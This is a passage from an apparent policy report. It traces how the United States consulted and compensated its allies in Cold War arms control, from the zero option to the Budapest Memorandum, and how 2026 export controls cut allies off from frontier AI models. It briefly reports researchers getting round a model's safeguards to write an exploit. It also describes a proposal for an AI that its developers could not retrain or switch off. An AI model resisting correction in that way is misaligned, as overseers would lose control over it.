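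Historians still disagree over whether Reagan consulted the allies on the zero option or only informed them of it. West Germany got what it had asked for, but possibly because of Perle. A negotiator can follow an ally's advice in effect while acting for other reasons.

In July 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, agreed with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, on a limit of 75 launchers each during a walk in the woods near Geneva. He had told no ally, and only one official in his own government knew the details. The White House rejected the plan. Nuti writes that the allies were annoyed that they had not been consulted but pleased that Nitze had tried to reach a deal.

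Britain did better with the next American move. In September 1982 a Foreign Office official, David Gillmore, suggested to Richard Burt, by then chair of the Special Consultative Group, that they work out fallback positions together. He warned that any leak would make the zero option untenable as an opening position. The foreign secretary, Francis Pym, put the case to the new US secretary of state, George Shultz, in December, and in February told Vice-President George Bush that the moment to move might be very close. Thatcher wrote to Reagan on 18 February, and on 23 March he told her that the United States was ready to negotiate an interim agreement that would leave both sides with some missiles.

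British ministers turned down a West German invitation to discuss the matter jointly with Italy because they feared Reagan's hardliners would accuse the Europeans of ganging up. Perle made that accusation anyway. Barton thinks Perle exaggerated, but finds that British officials had been feeding ideas into American policy at its earliest stage for nearly six months. They had learned from the zero option that early views "carry twice the weight" of later ones. But Reagan needed little persuading, and Congress was pressing him too, so British advice probably affected the timing and preparation of the offer more than its direction.

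On the day he wrote to Thatcher, Reagan also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to develop defences against ballistic missiles. The announcement surprised the allies and many in his own administration. Britain had received no warning, even though the United States had consulted it closely on another subject for six months.

### Reykjavik

The Soviet delegation left the missile talks in Geneva in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe, and the talks resumed in March 1985. On 11 and 12 October 1986 Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik. They came close to agreeing to keep no intermediate-range missiles in Europe and 100 warheads each on such missiles elsewhere. That went well beyond the American offer of three weeks earlier, but zero had been the declared Western aim for five years. Reagan then proposed, without consulting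 the allies, that both countries abolish their long-range ballistic missiles within ten years.

Thatcher later wrote that she felt "as if there had been an earthquake beneath my feet". Helmut Kohl, who had succeeded Schmidt, worried that the United States might separate its own security from Europe's. President François Mitterrand of France worried less about missiles in Europe than about what an end to the superpowers' long-range missiles would mean for France's own.

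The summit failed because Gorbachev would not agree to anything unless Reagan accepted limits on missile defence. The failure gave the allies time to react. The Nuclear Planning Group met in Scotland ten days later, and Kohl visited Washington the same week. Thatcher saw Reagan in November and urged him to drop the ten-year plan and concentrate on intermediate-range missiles, which he did. NATO never mentioned abolishing long-range missiles in its statements that winter. Thatcher believed that her intervention had been critical, but Gorbachev's condition had already blocked the plan, so it is uncertain how much difference she made.

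### The "double zero" and West Germany's missiles

In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his condition about missile defence. On 15 April he proposed to Shultz in Moscow that they also abolish shorter-range missiles, with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Americans replied that they had to consult their allies first, and Shultz went straight to Brussels to brief them. The allies could either accept the proposal or have NATO modernise its own shorter-range missiles, which few European governments wanted to explain to their voters.

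The answer took eight weeks, mostly because of the West German government. The foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wanted to accept. Many in Kohl's party did not, because the remaining nuclear weapons would be those with the shortest range, which could hit little except East and West Germany. On 15 May Kohl's office announced a position so confused that some newspapers reported that he opposed the proposal and others that he wanted an even more sweeping one. Two days later his party lost its majority in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. He sought support in London and Paris but did not find it, and on 1 June his government accepted.

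NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the "double zero" on 12 June, and the United States tabled it in Geneva four days later. Tim Geiger, in a chapter in Gassert and colleagues, shows that the ministers' communiqué repeated the German coalition's text almost word for word, including a commitment to later talks on short-range nuclear weapons. The British and French ministers had tried to weaken that commitment on 11 June, hours before the full session opened. Reagan's government had favoured the double zero from the start, and the allies did not change its position, but West Germany attached conditions to NATO's consent. Zadra judges that consultation worked better this time than at Reykjavik.

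The last obstacle was the West German air force's 72 old Pershing IA missiles, which had a range of about 750 kilometres and whose warheads stayed in American custody. Soviet negotiators insisted on eliminating these too. Reagan assured Kohl on 8 June that the question was "off the table". American diplomats in Geneva then let their German colleagues know that they would be very glad if Bonn solved the problem for them. On 18 August Kvitsinsky, by now the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, found Genscher on holiday in the south of France, warned him that the treaty was in danger, and suggested that West Germany act on its own initiative.

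On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle the missiles if the treaty took effect. He had not consulted the other allies or his Bavarian coalition partners, and the announcement surprised Washington. A week later the United States agreed to withdraw the warheads. The Soviet Union had wanted a multilateral treaty that would oblige West Germany to scrap the missiles, but the United States insisted on a bilateral one to keep strategic matters under its own control, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. So the treaty depended on a West German promise that was not in its text. Kohl was formally free to refuse, but he knew he would be blamed for losing the treaty.

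### Soviet inspectors on allied soil

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by mid-1991. The treaty allowed each country to inspect the other's bases, but many of the American bases were in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany. The United States could not promise Soviet inspectors entry to countries it did not govern, so it signed an agreement on inspections with the five host countries in Brussels on 11 December. The agreement took effect together with the treaty.

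In the *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, reproduced by the U.S. Department of Defense, the hosts agreed to admit Soviet inspectors and get them to a site within nine hours, but took on no other duties under the treaty. Each host and the United States had to keep a communication channel open around the clock. When the Soviet Union announced an inspection, American officials had to tell the host immediately, and they had to name the site at least an hour before the inspectors set off. The hosts could examine the inspectors' equipment and object to people with a criminal record. Under Article VI, the United States could not propose or accept any change to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts without their express agreement.

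That last clause gave the hosts a veto over a small part of a bilateral treaty. They also seem to have helped shape the rules. David Mellor, a British minister, told Parliament that the Americans had consulted their allies regularly and closely on the whole treaty, including the details of inspection. Ministers usually claim this, but Mellor's claim is easier to believe about inspections, because the Americans needed the hosts' consent for them.

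American companies run data centres in allied countries. If the United States ever let Chinese inspectors check computing power there, it would need an agreement of the same kind.

### When consultation mattered

Allied advice changed American policy most when the allies controlled something the Americans needed. In 1968 it was their signatures on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1979 sites for missiles, in August 1987 West Germany's Pershing IA missiles, and that December permission for inspectors to enter their territory. When the allies could offer only opinions, as in the talks on long-range weapons, they mostly got reassurance.

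Timing mattered nearly as much. Britain pressed its objections to the zero option right up to Reagan's decision and lost, then raised the interim offer six months ahead and largely got it. Allies had to be discreet to be consulted that early. Burt could not have explored fallback positions with a government that might leak them, and Kissinger could not have shown Brimelow the Soviet proposal in 1972 if he had expected a leak. Once a proposal is public, though, allies can be heard without keeping secrets. West German politicians argued openly about the double zero for weeks, and Bonn still got its wording into NATO's text.

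Reykjavik largely fits this account. On intermediate-range missiles, which needed sites in allied countries, Reagan stayed close to positions the allies already knew. He needed nothing from them to give up American long-range missiles, and he did not ask them about it. The two leaders went much further in two days than anyone had prepared for, so secrecy was not the problem. Thatcher's visit is harder to explain, because she had no such leverage either and Reagan listened to her. Her years of loyalty probably helped. But she could advise him only because the summit had failed. If Gorbachev had accepted on the spot, she would have been objecting to an agreed text.

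Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, which lapsed in August 2019. By then the allies had no missiles left to host. The European Leadership Network notes that the allies set up no equivalent of the Special Consultative Group to discuss the withdrawal. Its 2019 paper, *The Demise of the INF Treaty*, recommended reviving the practice of 1979, with experts from every ally consulting on equal terms and the United States willing to "lead but listen".

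Negotiators object that consultation slows talks down and leads to leaks. The dual-track decision did need about two years of preparation, and Bonn took eight weeks to decide on the double zero. Kissinger's private channel was probably faster than anything the allies could have joined. But the longest delay in the missile talks, from November 1983 to March 1985, followed a Soviet walkout and had nothing to do with consultation. The treaty was signed only six months after NATO's answer.

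The evidence that consulting allies causes leaks is weaker than the objection implies. Nitze told no ally about his walk in the woods, yet the story was public by early 1983. Britain kept the interim offer quiet for months. The main problem with secrecy is that it favours consulting only one or two trusted allies, and the others notice. British officials were uneasy in 1982 when they learned how closely Nitze was briefing the West Germans, and worried about a "special relationship" that excluded Britain.

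Eight weeks is long enough for a new AI model to overtake the one under discussion, but it is short compared with the year or more that a large deal would take to negotiate.

### Existing channels for AI

Allied governments have several places to talk to the United States about AI, but none was designed for discussing a negotiation with China. The most senior is the Group of Seven (G7), which includes Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Canada. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the G7's June summit in Évian, France, where the heads of several AI companies joined the leaders for lunch and the talks on AI covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers, although officials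 had updated it in May.

Three months later, Bessent proposed to China that the two countries share news of incidents, so the allies were at least familiar with the subject. But the G7's leaders meet only once a year, which makes it hard for them to comment on drafts. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Australia are not members, and South Korea attended the Évian summit only as a guest.

The network of national AI safety institutes has the expertise to tell governments whether a proposed limit makes technical sense. Since the network started work in San Francisco in November 2024, government testers from the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the European Union and a few other places have compared methods and run joint tests of models. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had testing agreements with five leading developers by May 2026. In June, however, Trump's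 executive order on frontier models gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and only a consultative role to the center's parent institute. Allies that give their views to the center may therefore have little influence on American policy.

On paper, the planned US-EU technology dialogue comes closest to what consultation on a China deal would need. Officials expected it to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. In early July an EU delegation was still in the United States to settle the dialogue's scope, how often it would meet and at what level, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The European Commission had already said that EU law was not up for negotiation. European officials could use the dialogue to reach the people who negotiate with He Lifeng if Treasury officials take part, but if the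 United States sends trade specialists instead, they may learn about a China deal at the same time as everyone else.

The United States also leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies that had 24 signatories after its June summit, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. These governments control parts of the supply chain that the United States needs, and allied advice carried most weight in the Cold War when allies controlled something it needed. But Pax Silica's focus is supplies, and its June statement on AI was about growth. That summer the American government blocked allies' access to Anthropic's strongest models, then lifted the restriction, and the Commerce Department can impose it again. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, "rather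 than having something that gets imposed".

NATO's nuclear committees are still working. The High Level Group met in Brussels on 25 February 2026 and practised its consultation procedure (NATO, 2026). The group would be a natural place to ask what the Shenzhen pledge on human control means for allied forces, at least on nuclear weapons, but Japan, South Korea and Australia are not members.

China's most likely channel for consulting its partners is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Tanner and colleagues mention no role for its members in China's talks with the United States. China may sound out Russia privately, but there is no clear public evidence that it consults any partner on AI before it negotiates.

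In 1987 even the Soviet Union needed its allies' consent before American inspectors could visit its bases in Eastern Europe. China does not need much from its partners for an incident channel, but it would need more for a deal covering the computing power its companies rent abroad, because the governments hosting those data centres would have to let someone check them.

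## Side guarantees

A *side guarantee* is a promise that one negotiator makes to its own ally, outside the main deal, to make up for what the ally loses under the deal. A protector can offer one even after negotiating with the adversary alone. Unlike consultation, which may change the deal, a side guarantee leaves the terms as they are, and the other negotiator may not know about it.

Side guarantees come in four kinds. In a *promise of protection*, the protector promises to defend the ally, or at least to act if someone attacks it. In a *promise about what the deal does not forbid*, the protector tells the ally which existing arrangements will continue under the deal. In a *promise of access*, the protector commits to keep supplying something, such as missiles, reactor fuel or the use of an AI model. In *compensation*, the protector gives the ally money, weapons or something else it values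 in return for what it gives up. The F-104s that Turkey bargained for in 1962 were compensation, while the Polaris submarines were partly compensation and partly protection.

An ally can count aircraft as they arrive, but it learns whether a promise to defend it will be kept only when someone attacks. Until then, it has to judge the promise by whether the protector wrote it down, made it in public, and backed it with troops or a law.

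### West Germany and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

West Germany had renounced making nuclear weapons on its own soil in 1954, but its government still disliked the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers, and his finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, compared the draft to the Treaty of Versailles. West German politicians feared that the treaty would rule out a future European nuclear force and give Soviet diplomats a pretext to attack NATO's existing arrangements. They also noticed that the treaty might be permanent, whereas members could leave NATO from 1969.

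In April 1967, American officials gave the NATO allies written interpretations of the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. These held that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, and that it prohibited the transfer of nuclear bombs and warheads, or of control over them. The United States could therefore still plan nuclear strategy with its allies and sell them the aircraft and missiles that carry warheads. It could also keep its own warheads on their territory, because it would not transfer them unless a decision were made to go to war, at which point "the treaty would no longer be controlling". A future European federation could inherit the British or French arsenal if it had taken over its members' defence and foreign policy, but a joint force of separate states could not.

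American officials also showed the interpretations to Soviet diplomats, who raised no objection. William Alberque argues in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017) that the Soviet government understood what it was accepting. The interpretations became public in July 1968, when President Johnson sent the treaty to the Senate. Senators therefore knew about them before consenting to the treaty, which made it harder for a later president to disown them.

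The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came with a weak promise of protection. In June 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union backed a UN Security Council resolution promising immediate Council action if someone attacked a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons, but each of the three could veto that action. West Germany relied on NATO and on more than 200,000 American troops stationed there. When Willy Brandt's government signed the treaty in November 1969, it said it assumed that NATO would go on protecting West Germany. Parliament did not ratify the treaty until the mid-1970s.

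The United States has kept the interpretive promise for more than half a century, and it still stations nuclear bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in a war. In recent years, Russian diplomats have called this arrangement a breach of the treaty. Their objection has been weaker since 2023, when Russia announced that it was stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus.

### SALT II and circumvention

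The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, limited the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers. Soviet negotiators wanted a clause against transferring such weapons or their technology to other countries, which would have harmed Britain, whose submarines carried American missiles. American negotiators refused but accepted Article XII, in which each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner".

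The allies wanted to know what Article XII covered. On 29 June the United States told the North Atlantic Council that the article only spelled out a duty every treaty party already has and added nothing to the specific limits. It said that existing cooperation with allies, including the modernisation of their forces, would continue, and that it would consider future requests for weapons case by case. This left the allies in some doubt, because Washington would decide each request. The Soviet Union could also have read the article much more broadly, and the American statement did not bind it.

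The United States soon kept the promise in Britain's case. In July 1980 Carter agreed to sell Britain Trident missiles, a type that SALT II counted, and Reagan later agreed to sell it a more powerful version. But Carter had already asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never took effect. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if Moscow could have cited a binding Article XII.

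A US-China limit on training large AI models would need a similar article, since a company could rent computing power in an ally's data centres. The allies would ask the same question, and the answer "case by case" would probably worry them more than it worried Britain, which had already cooperated with the United States on nuclear weapons for decades.

### The Six Assurances to Taiwan

In the summer of 1982 American and Chinese diplomats were negotiating a communiqué on American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States had ended its defence treaty with the island in 1980, after giving the required year's notice. On 14 July James Lilley, who headed the unofficial American mission in Taipei, read six points to President Chiang Ching-kuo. The United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It had not changed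 its position on sovereignty over Taiwan. It would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taiwan to negotiate.

In the communiqué of 17 August, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales gradually. The same day, Reagan signed a secret memorandum making any reduction depend on China's commitment to a peaceful settlement.

Only the last two of the six points, on mediation and pressure, are promises about the future. The other four describe what American negotiators had or had not conceded by July 1982. A later president could therefore consult Beijing about arms sales without making any of those four false, although he would plainly be breaking the commitment Chiang took them to be.

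Lilley gave the assurances orally. American officials repeated much of their content to Congress that August, but the State Department did not publish the underlying cables until 2020. In 2016 both houses of Congress endorsed the assurances in a nonbinding resolution. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 gives firmer support because it is a statute and requires the United States to make defensive arms available, though it does not require the United States to defend the island.

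American arms sales continued for four decades, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters, which was hard to reconcile with the communiqué. For a long time, then, the United States favoured the private assurance over the public text. The assurance is less secure in 2026, because a promise not to consult Beijing means little if the sales themselves are open to negotiation, as Trump has suggested.

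### Ukraine, 1992 to 1994

Ukraine had no alliance with the United States and was a third party to START I, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991. When the Soviet Union broke up that December, the Soviet weapons it limited were left in four countries. About 1,900 long-range warheads were on Ukrainian territory, with the launch codes in Moscow. Under the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined START I alongside Russia and promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states as soon as possible.

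In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved START I with a long list of conditions and declared that the promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind Ukraine. Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed on terms in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Within ten months Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to start the exchange, and also paid for dismantling missiles.

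The promise of protection followed in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if a dispute arose. They also agreed to seek Security Council action if nuclear weapons were used in an attack on Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested the duty to fight that NATO members have. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use the word for "guarantees".

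The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996, and Ukraine received the fuel it had been promised. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, declined to attend the consultations that Ukraine requested under the memorandum, and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Britain and the United States have sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, which is more than the memorandum strictly required of them, but Ukrainians had hoped for commitments that the text did not contain.

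| Promise | Kind | Written | Public | Backing | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1967 | What the deal does not forbid | Yes | From July 1968 | US troops in Europe; the Senate had the text | Yes |
| Statement on SALT II, 1979 | What the deal does not forbid; access | Yes | Yes | US troops in Europe | Yes, but the treaty never took effect |
| Six Assurances, 1982 | Mainly what the deal does not forbid | Read aloud from cabled instructions | Partly in 1982, cables in 2020 | Taiwan Relations Act, for arms sales | Largely; in doubt in 2026 |
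| Moscow statement on Ukraine, January 1994 | Compensation | Yes | Mostly | Fuel and warheads changed hands in stages | Yes |
| Budapest Memorandum, December 1994 | Protection | Yes | Yes | None | Not by Russia |

The kept promises in the table suited the governments that made them. The United States wanted NATO's nuclear arrangements to continue anyway, and Ukraine's compensation worked because each side delivered in instalments and could stop if the other did. Writing and publicity don't explain which promises were kept. The Budapest Memorandum, the one that was broken, was written and as public as any of the others, while the Six Assurances, which Lilley read aloud, outlasted many signed agreements. Five promises are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern should worry an ally whose protector would gain by breaking its word.

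### Do guarantees restrain allied weapons programmes?

Protectors also use guarantees to stop allies building weapons of their own. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber analyzed year-by-year data on countries after the Second World War and found that those with a guarantee from a nuclear-armed state were less likely to seek the bomb. They also studied the case of South Korea to check that the mechanism worked as the statistics suggested.

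Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* separated commitments by form, since a treaty, a garrison and a nuclear weapon on the ally's territory place different burdens on the protector. Reiter found the clearest restraint on proliferation where the protector stationed its own nuclear weapons in the ally's country. This fits the table, in which commitments backed by something physical did best.

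Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and only ten have acquired them, so one or two cases can shift the estimates a good deal. Britain, France, China and North Korea each tested a first bomb while they had a defence treaty with a nuclear power. Protectors also choose whom to protect. The statistics will understate the effect of guarantees if protectors favour countries that might otherwise build a bomb, and overstate it if they favour countries that are content without one.

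A guarantee also gives the United States something to take away, so it is hard to separate the effect of the promise from that of the threat to withdraw it. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions because the United States threatened to withdraw its protection. South Korea's case points the same way. It had a treaty with the United States, and American troops and nuclear weapons on its soil, but President Park Chung-hee still started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Nixon withdrew a division. Park stopped under heavy American pressure.

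A national AI programme is harder to restrain than a nuclear weapons programme because a country that builds a strong AI model can sell it, run hospitals with it and defend its networks, whereas a warhead has no commercial use. The evidence on nuclear weapons therefore probably gives an upper limit on what a similar guarantee could achieve for AI.

### When an ally should hedge

Suppose an ally would lose 100 units if it were abandoned. It can hedge by, for example, finding a second supplier or running a modest programme of its own. The hedge costs 8 units and would reduce the loss from abandonment by 40. If *p* is the chance of abandonment, the ally expects to lose 100*p* without the hedge and 8 + 60*p* with it. These are equal when *p* is 20 per cent, so the ally should hedge if the chance is higher than that. For example, hedging lowers the expected loss from 30 to 26 if *p* is 30 per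 cent, but raises it from 10 to 14 if *p* is 10 per cent.

A side guarantee can lower either the chance of abandonment or the loss from it. A promise that cuts the chance from 30 to 15 per cent makes the hedge unnecessary, if the ally believes it. If the ally thinks there is an even chance that the promise is empty, it should put the chance of abandonment at 22.5 per cent and still hedge. If compensation halves the loss to 50 and the hedge still saves two-fifths of the loss, the hedge saves only 20 and is worthwhile only when the chance of abandonment is above 40 per cent.

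Hedging may also make the protector feel less needed or take offence. If that raises the chance of abandonment by five percentage points, the threshold rises from 20 to 27.5 per cent. This risk is one reason allies often hedge quietly.

Long build times, however, strengthen the case for hedging. If a hedge takes years to build, an ally can't wait for trouble before starting, so it should consider the chance that its protector will fail it at some point in the hedge's whole life. A 3 per cent risk each year adds up to about 26 per cent over ten years. An ally can therefore be right to hedge against a protector it expects to be reliable next year. All the figures here are invented, and no government could estimate its own with much confidence, but an ally only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on.

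### Access to American AI models in 2026

In 2026, allied governments pressed most for a promise of access to advanced AI models. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had been giving selected organisations its strongest models for finding software flaws. About 50 partners received Mythos Preview in April. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an offer to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet security requirements. The countries included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France and Germany, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relied on a Financial Times source. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the European Union negotiated access to the next model, Mythos 5, for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, around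 the same time.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

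A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but if it was right, the order cut allies off from an American model while a Chinese competitor with the same ability stayed on the market.

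The order treated a Japanese ministry the same as a Chinese spy agency. One of its legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and the law firm Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using such grounds against every foreign person (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The other was a power over emerging technologies that Congress had granted in 2018 and the Commerce Department had never used, according to an expert cited by the Miami Herald. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls also did not go through an interagency review, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of them, told Congress that none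 was required (S&P Global, 2026).

Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA was cut off. Several G7 leaders raised the problem at their summit in Évian that week, mainly with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the opening dinner. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models. Diplomats told Reuters that those partners could be countries or companies (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

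On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, but this time the phrase referred to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

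Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company fell short (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Every promise in the letter was from Anthropic to the American government. Neither Lutnick nor anyone else in Washington promised an allied government anything, so strictly speaking the United States broke no guarantee in June. The allies had relied on an offer from a company that could not honor it once its own government objected.

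The controls lasted less than three weeks, and there was a serious reason to be careful with models that can break into computer systems. The following months were more telling for the allies. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described an administration choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). That was a long time for a cybersecurity agency to work without a tool that others were already using.

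Britain was one of the few countries that could evaluate Mythos early on (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*), and its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. But in late September, the week Xi visited Washington, the White House was asking for an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the reason as "Because they're American companies". Nobody has linked the request to the talks with Xi, but it would still matter to them, because an ally that cannot test a model cannot check whether a US-China limit on such models is being observed.

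Allied governments have concluded that they should hedge. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that these governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expects much of the world to lean more towards Chinese models that anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. These models are weaker than the best American ones, but no foreign government can switch them off once they have been downloaded.

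### Could a promise of access hold?

The most developed proposal for guaranteed access appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It is a plan for countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Its author expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks the United States could end up producing almost all of the world's output.

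Access might be enough to prevent that if two conditions hold. First, AI companies would have to capture only a small part of the wealth their models create, with the rest going to the owners of factories, skilled labour, trusted brands and everything else that AI needs to be useful. Second, most of those owners would have to be outside the United States. Countries that can buy frontier AI on equal terms would then stay prosperous without building it. The first condition depends on competition, since a single company with no rivals could charge much more.

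A Forethought paper suggests several ways for middle powers to secure access to AI. They could host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed use of the companies' models, and could buy large stakes in those companies when they go public. They could use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive, and support American foreign policy so that the United States wants them strong. They could also build a relationship with China as a second supplier. The paper gives this last idea the most weight, arguing that the United States will keep its word only if allies have an alternative. The threat to turn to China would include selling it chips and chip-making equipment.

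The order of June 2026 is a hard test for the milder ideas. It applied to people by nationality, wherever they were, so a data centre outside Tokyo would not have kept Japanese users connected unless Japan had been ready to defy the order on its own soil. Shareholders cannot vote to exempt a company from export law. A company whose model is heavily used abroad loses money when access stops, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to lobby for an end to the controls, but the government that imposed them did not bear most of that loss.

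Turning to China would give an ally bargaining power, but it could also cause the abandonment it was meant to prevent, like the hedge that raised the risk by five points. That bargaining power would be much weaker if the United States and China agreed to restrict the same models, because China would be a party to the restriction.

The plan's most drastic proposal is meant for a later stage, when governments take superintelligence seriously. Allies would supply chips in return for access, and American data centres would carry kill switches so that allies could destroy them if the United States withdrew that access. The author credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposal addresses the right problem, since the United States would be tempted to break its promise once superintelligence had made allied help unnecessary. But using the switches would be close to an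 act of war, and an American president would have little reason to give foreign governments the means to wreck the country's most valuable industry unless the allies' chips were indispensable at that moment.

As a fallback, the author proposes building the guarantee into the AI itself. Developers would train superintelligence to refuse to help the United States or China subjugate other countries, and perhaps also to keep access equal. In the hopeful version, the United States gives up little, because it can still grow rich and has no wish to conquer Japan. In the pessimistic version, it must be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one that would obey, which amounts to giving a machine permanent power. The author admits that this might look insane to Americans and would be very hard for outsiders to verify, since checking one training run would not be enough.

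Forethought's author also argues that allied bargaining power shrinks as the United States pulls ahead, so allies should push for binding terms early. Ukraine's experience supports this. It received reactor fuel while it still had warheads to hand over, but the security assurances it held after giving them up did not stop Russia's invasion. An ally negotiating over AI would do better to exchange chips for AI access in small instalments, with each side continuing only while the other does, than to rely on a single promise about what the United States will do once it no longer needs its allies.

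## Independent national programmes

An *independent national programme* is a capability that an ally builds and controls itself so that it does not have to rely on a partner's promises. Few programmes are independent in every respect. It helps to sort them by whether the partner could stop the ally from using the capability tomorrow, and whether it could stop the ally from still having one in ten years.

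France built its nuclear force largely on its own. French scientists tested a bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960, and French industry went on to build the warheads, bombers, missiles and submarines. But the first French force needed American help, because President Charles de Gaulle's Mirage IV bombers could not reach distant Soviet targets without refuelling in flight. France bought 12 American tanker aircraft to refuel them.

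Britain has its own nuclear force but relies on American equipment. In 1960 the British government gave up its own long-range missile and counted on Skybolt, an American missile that British bombers would carry. President Dwight Eisenhower had promised it to the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at about the time Macmillan let American missile submarines use a Scottish base. Late in 1962 McNamara cancelled Skybolt because it was expensive and kept failing its tests. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December and got a better weapon, the submarine-launched Polaris missile. Britain would build the submarines and warheads, and would assign the force to NATO unless its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Kennedy offered de Gaulle Polaris on similar terms. De Gaulle refused in January 1963, partly because France had no submarines or warheads that could use it.

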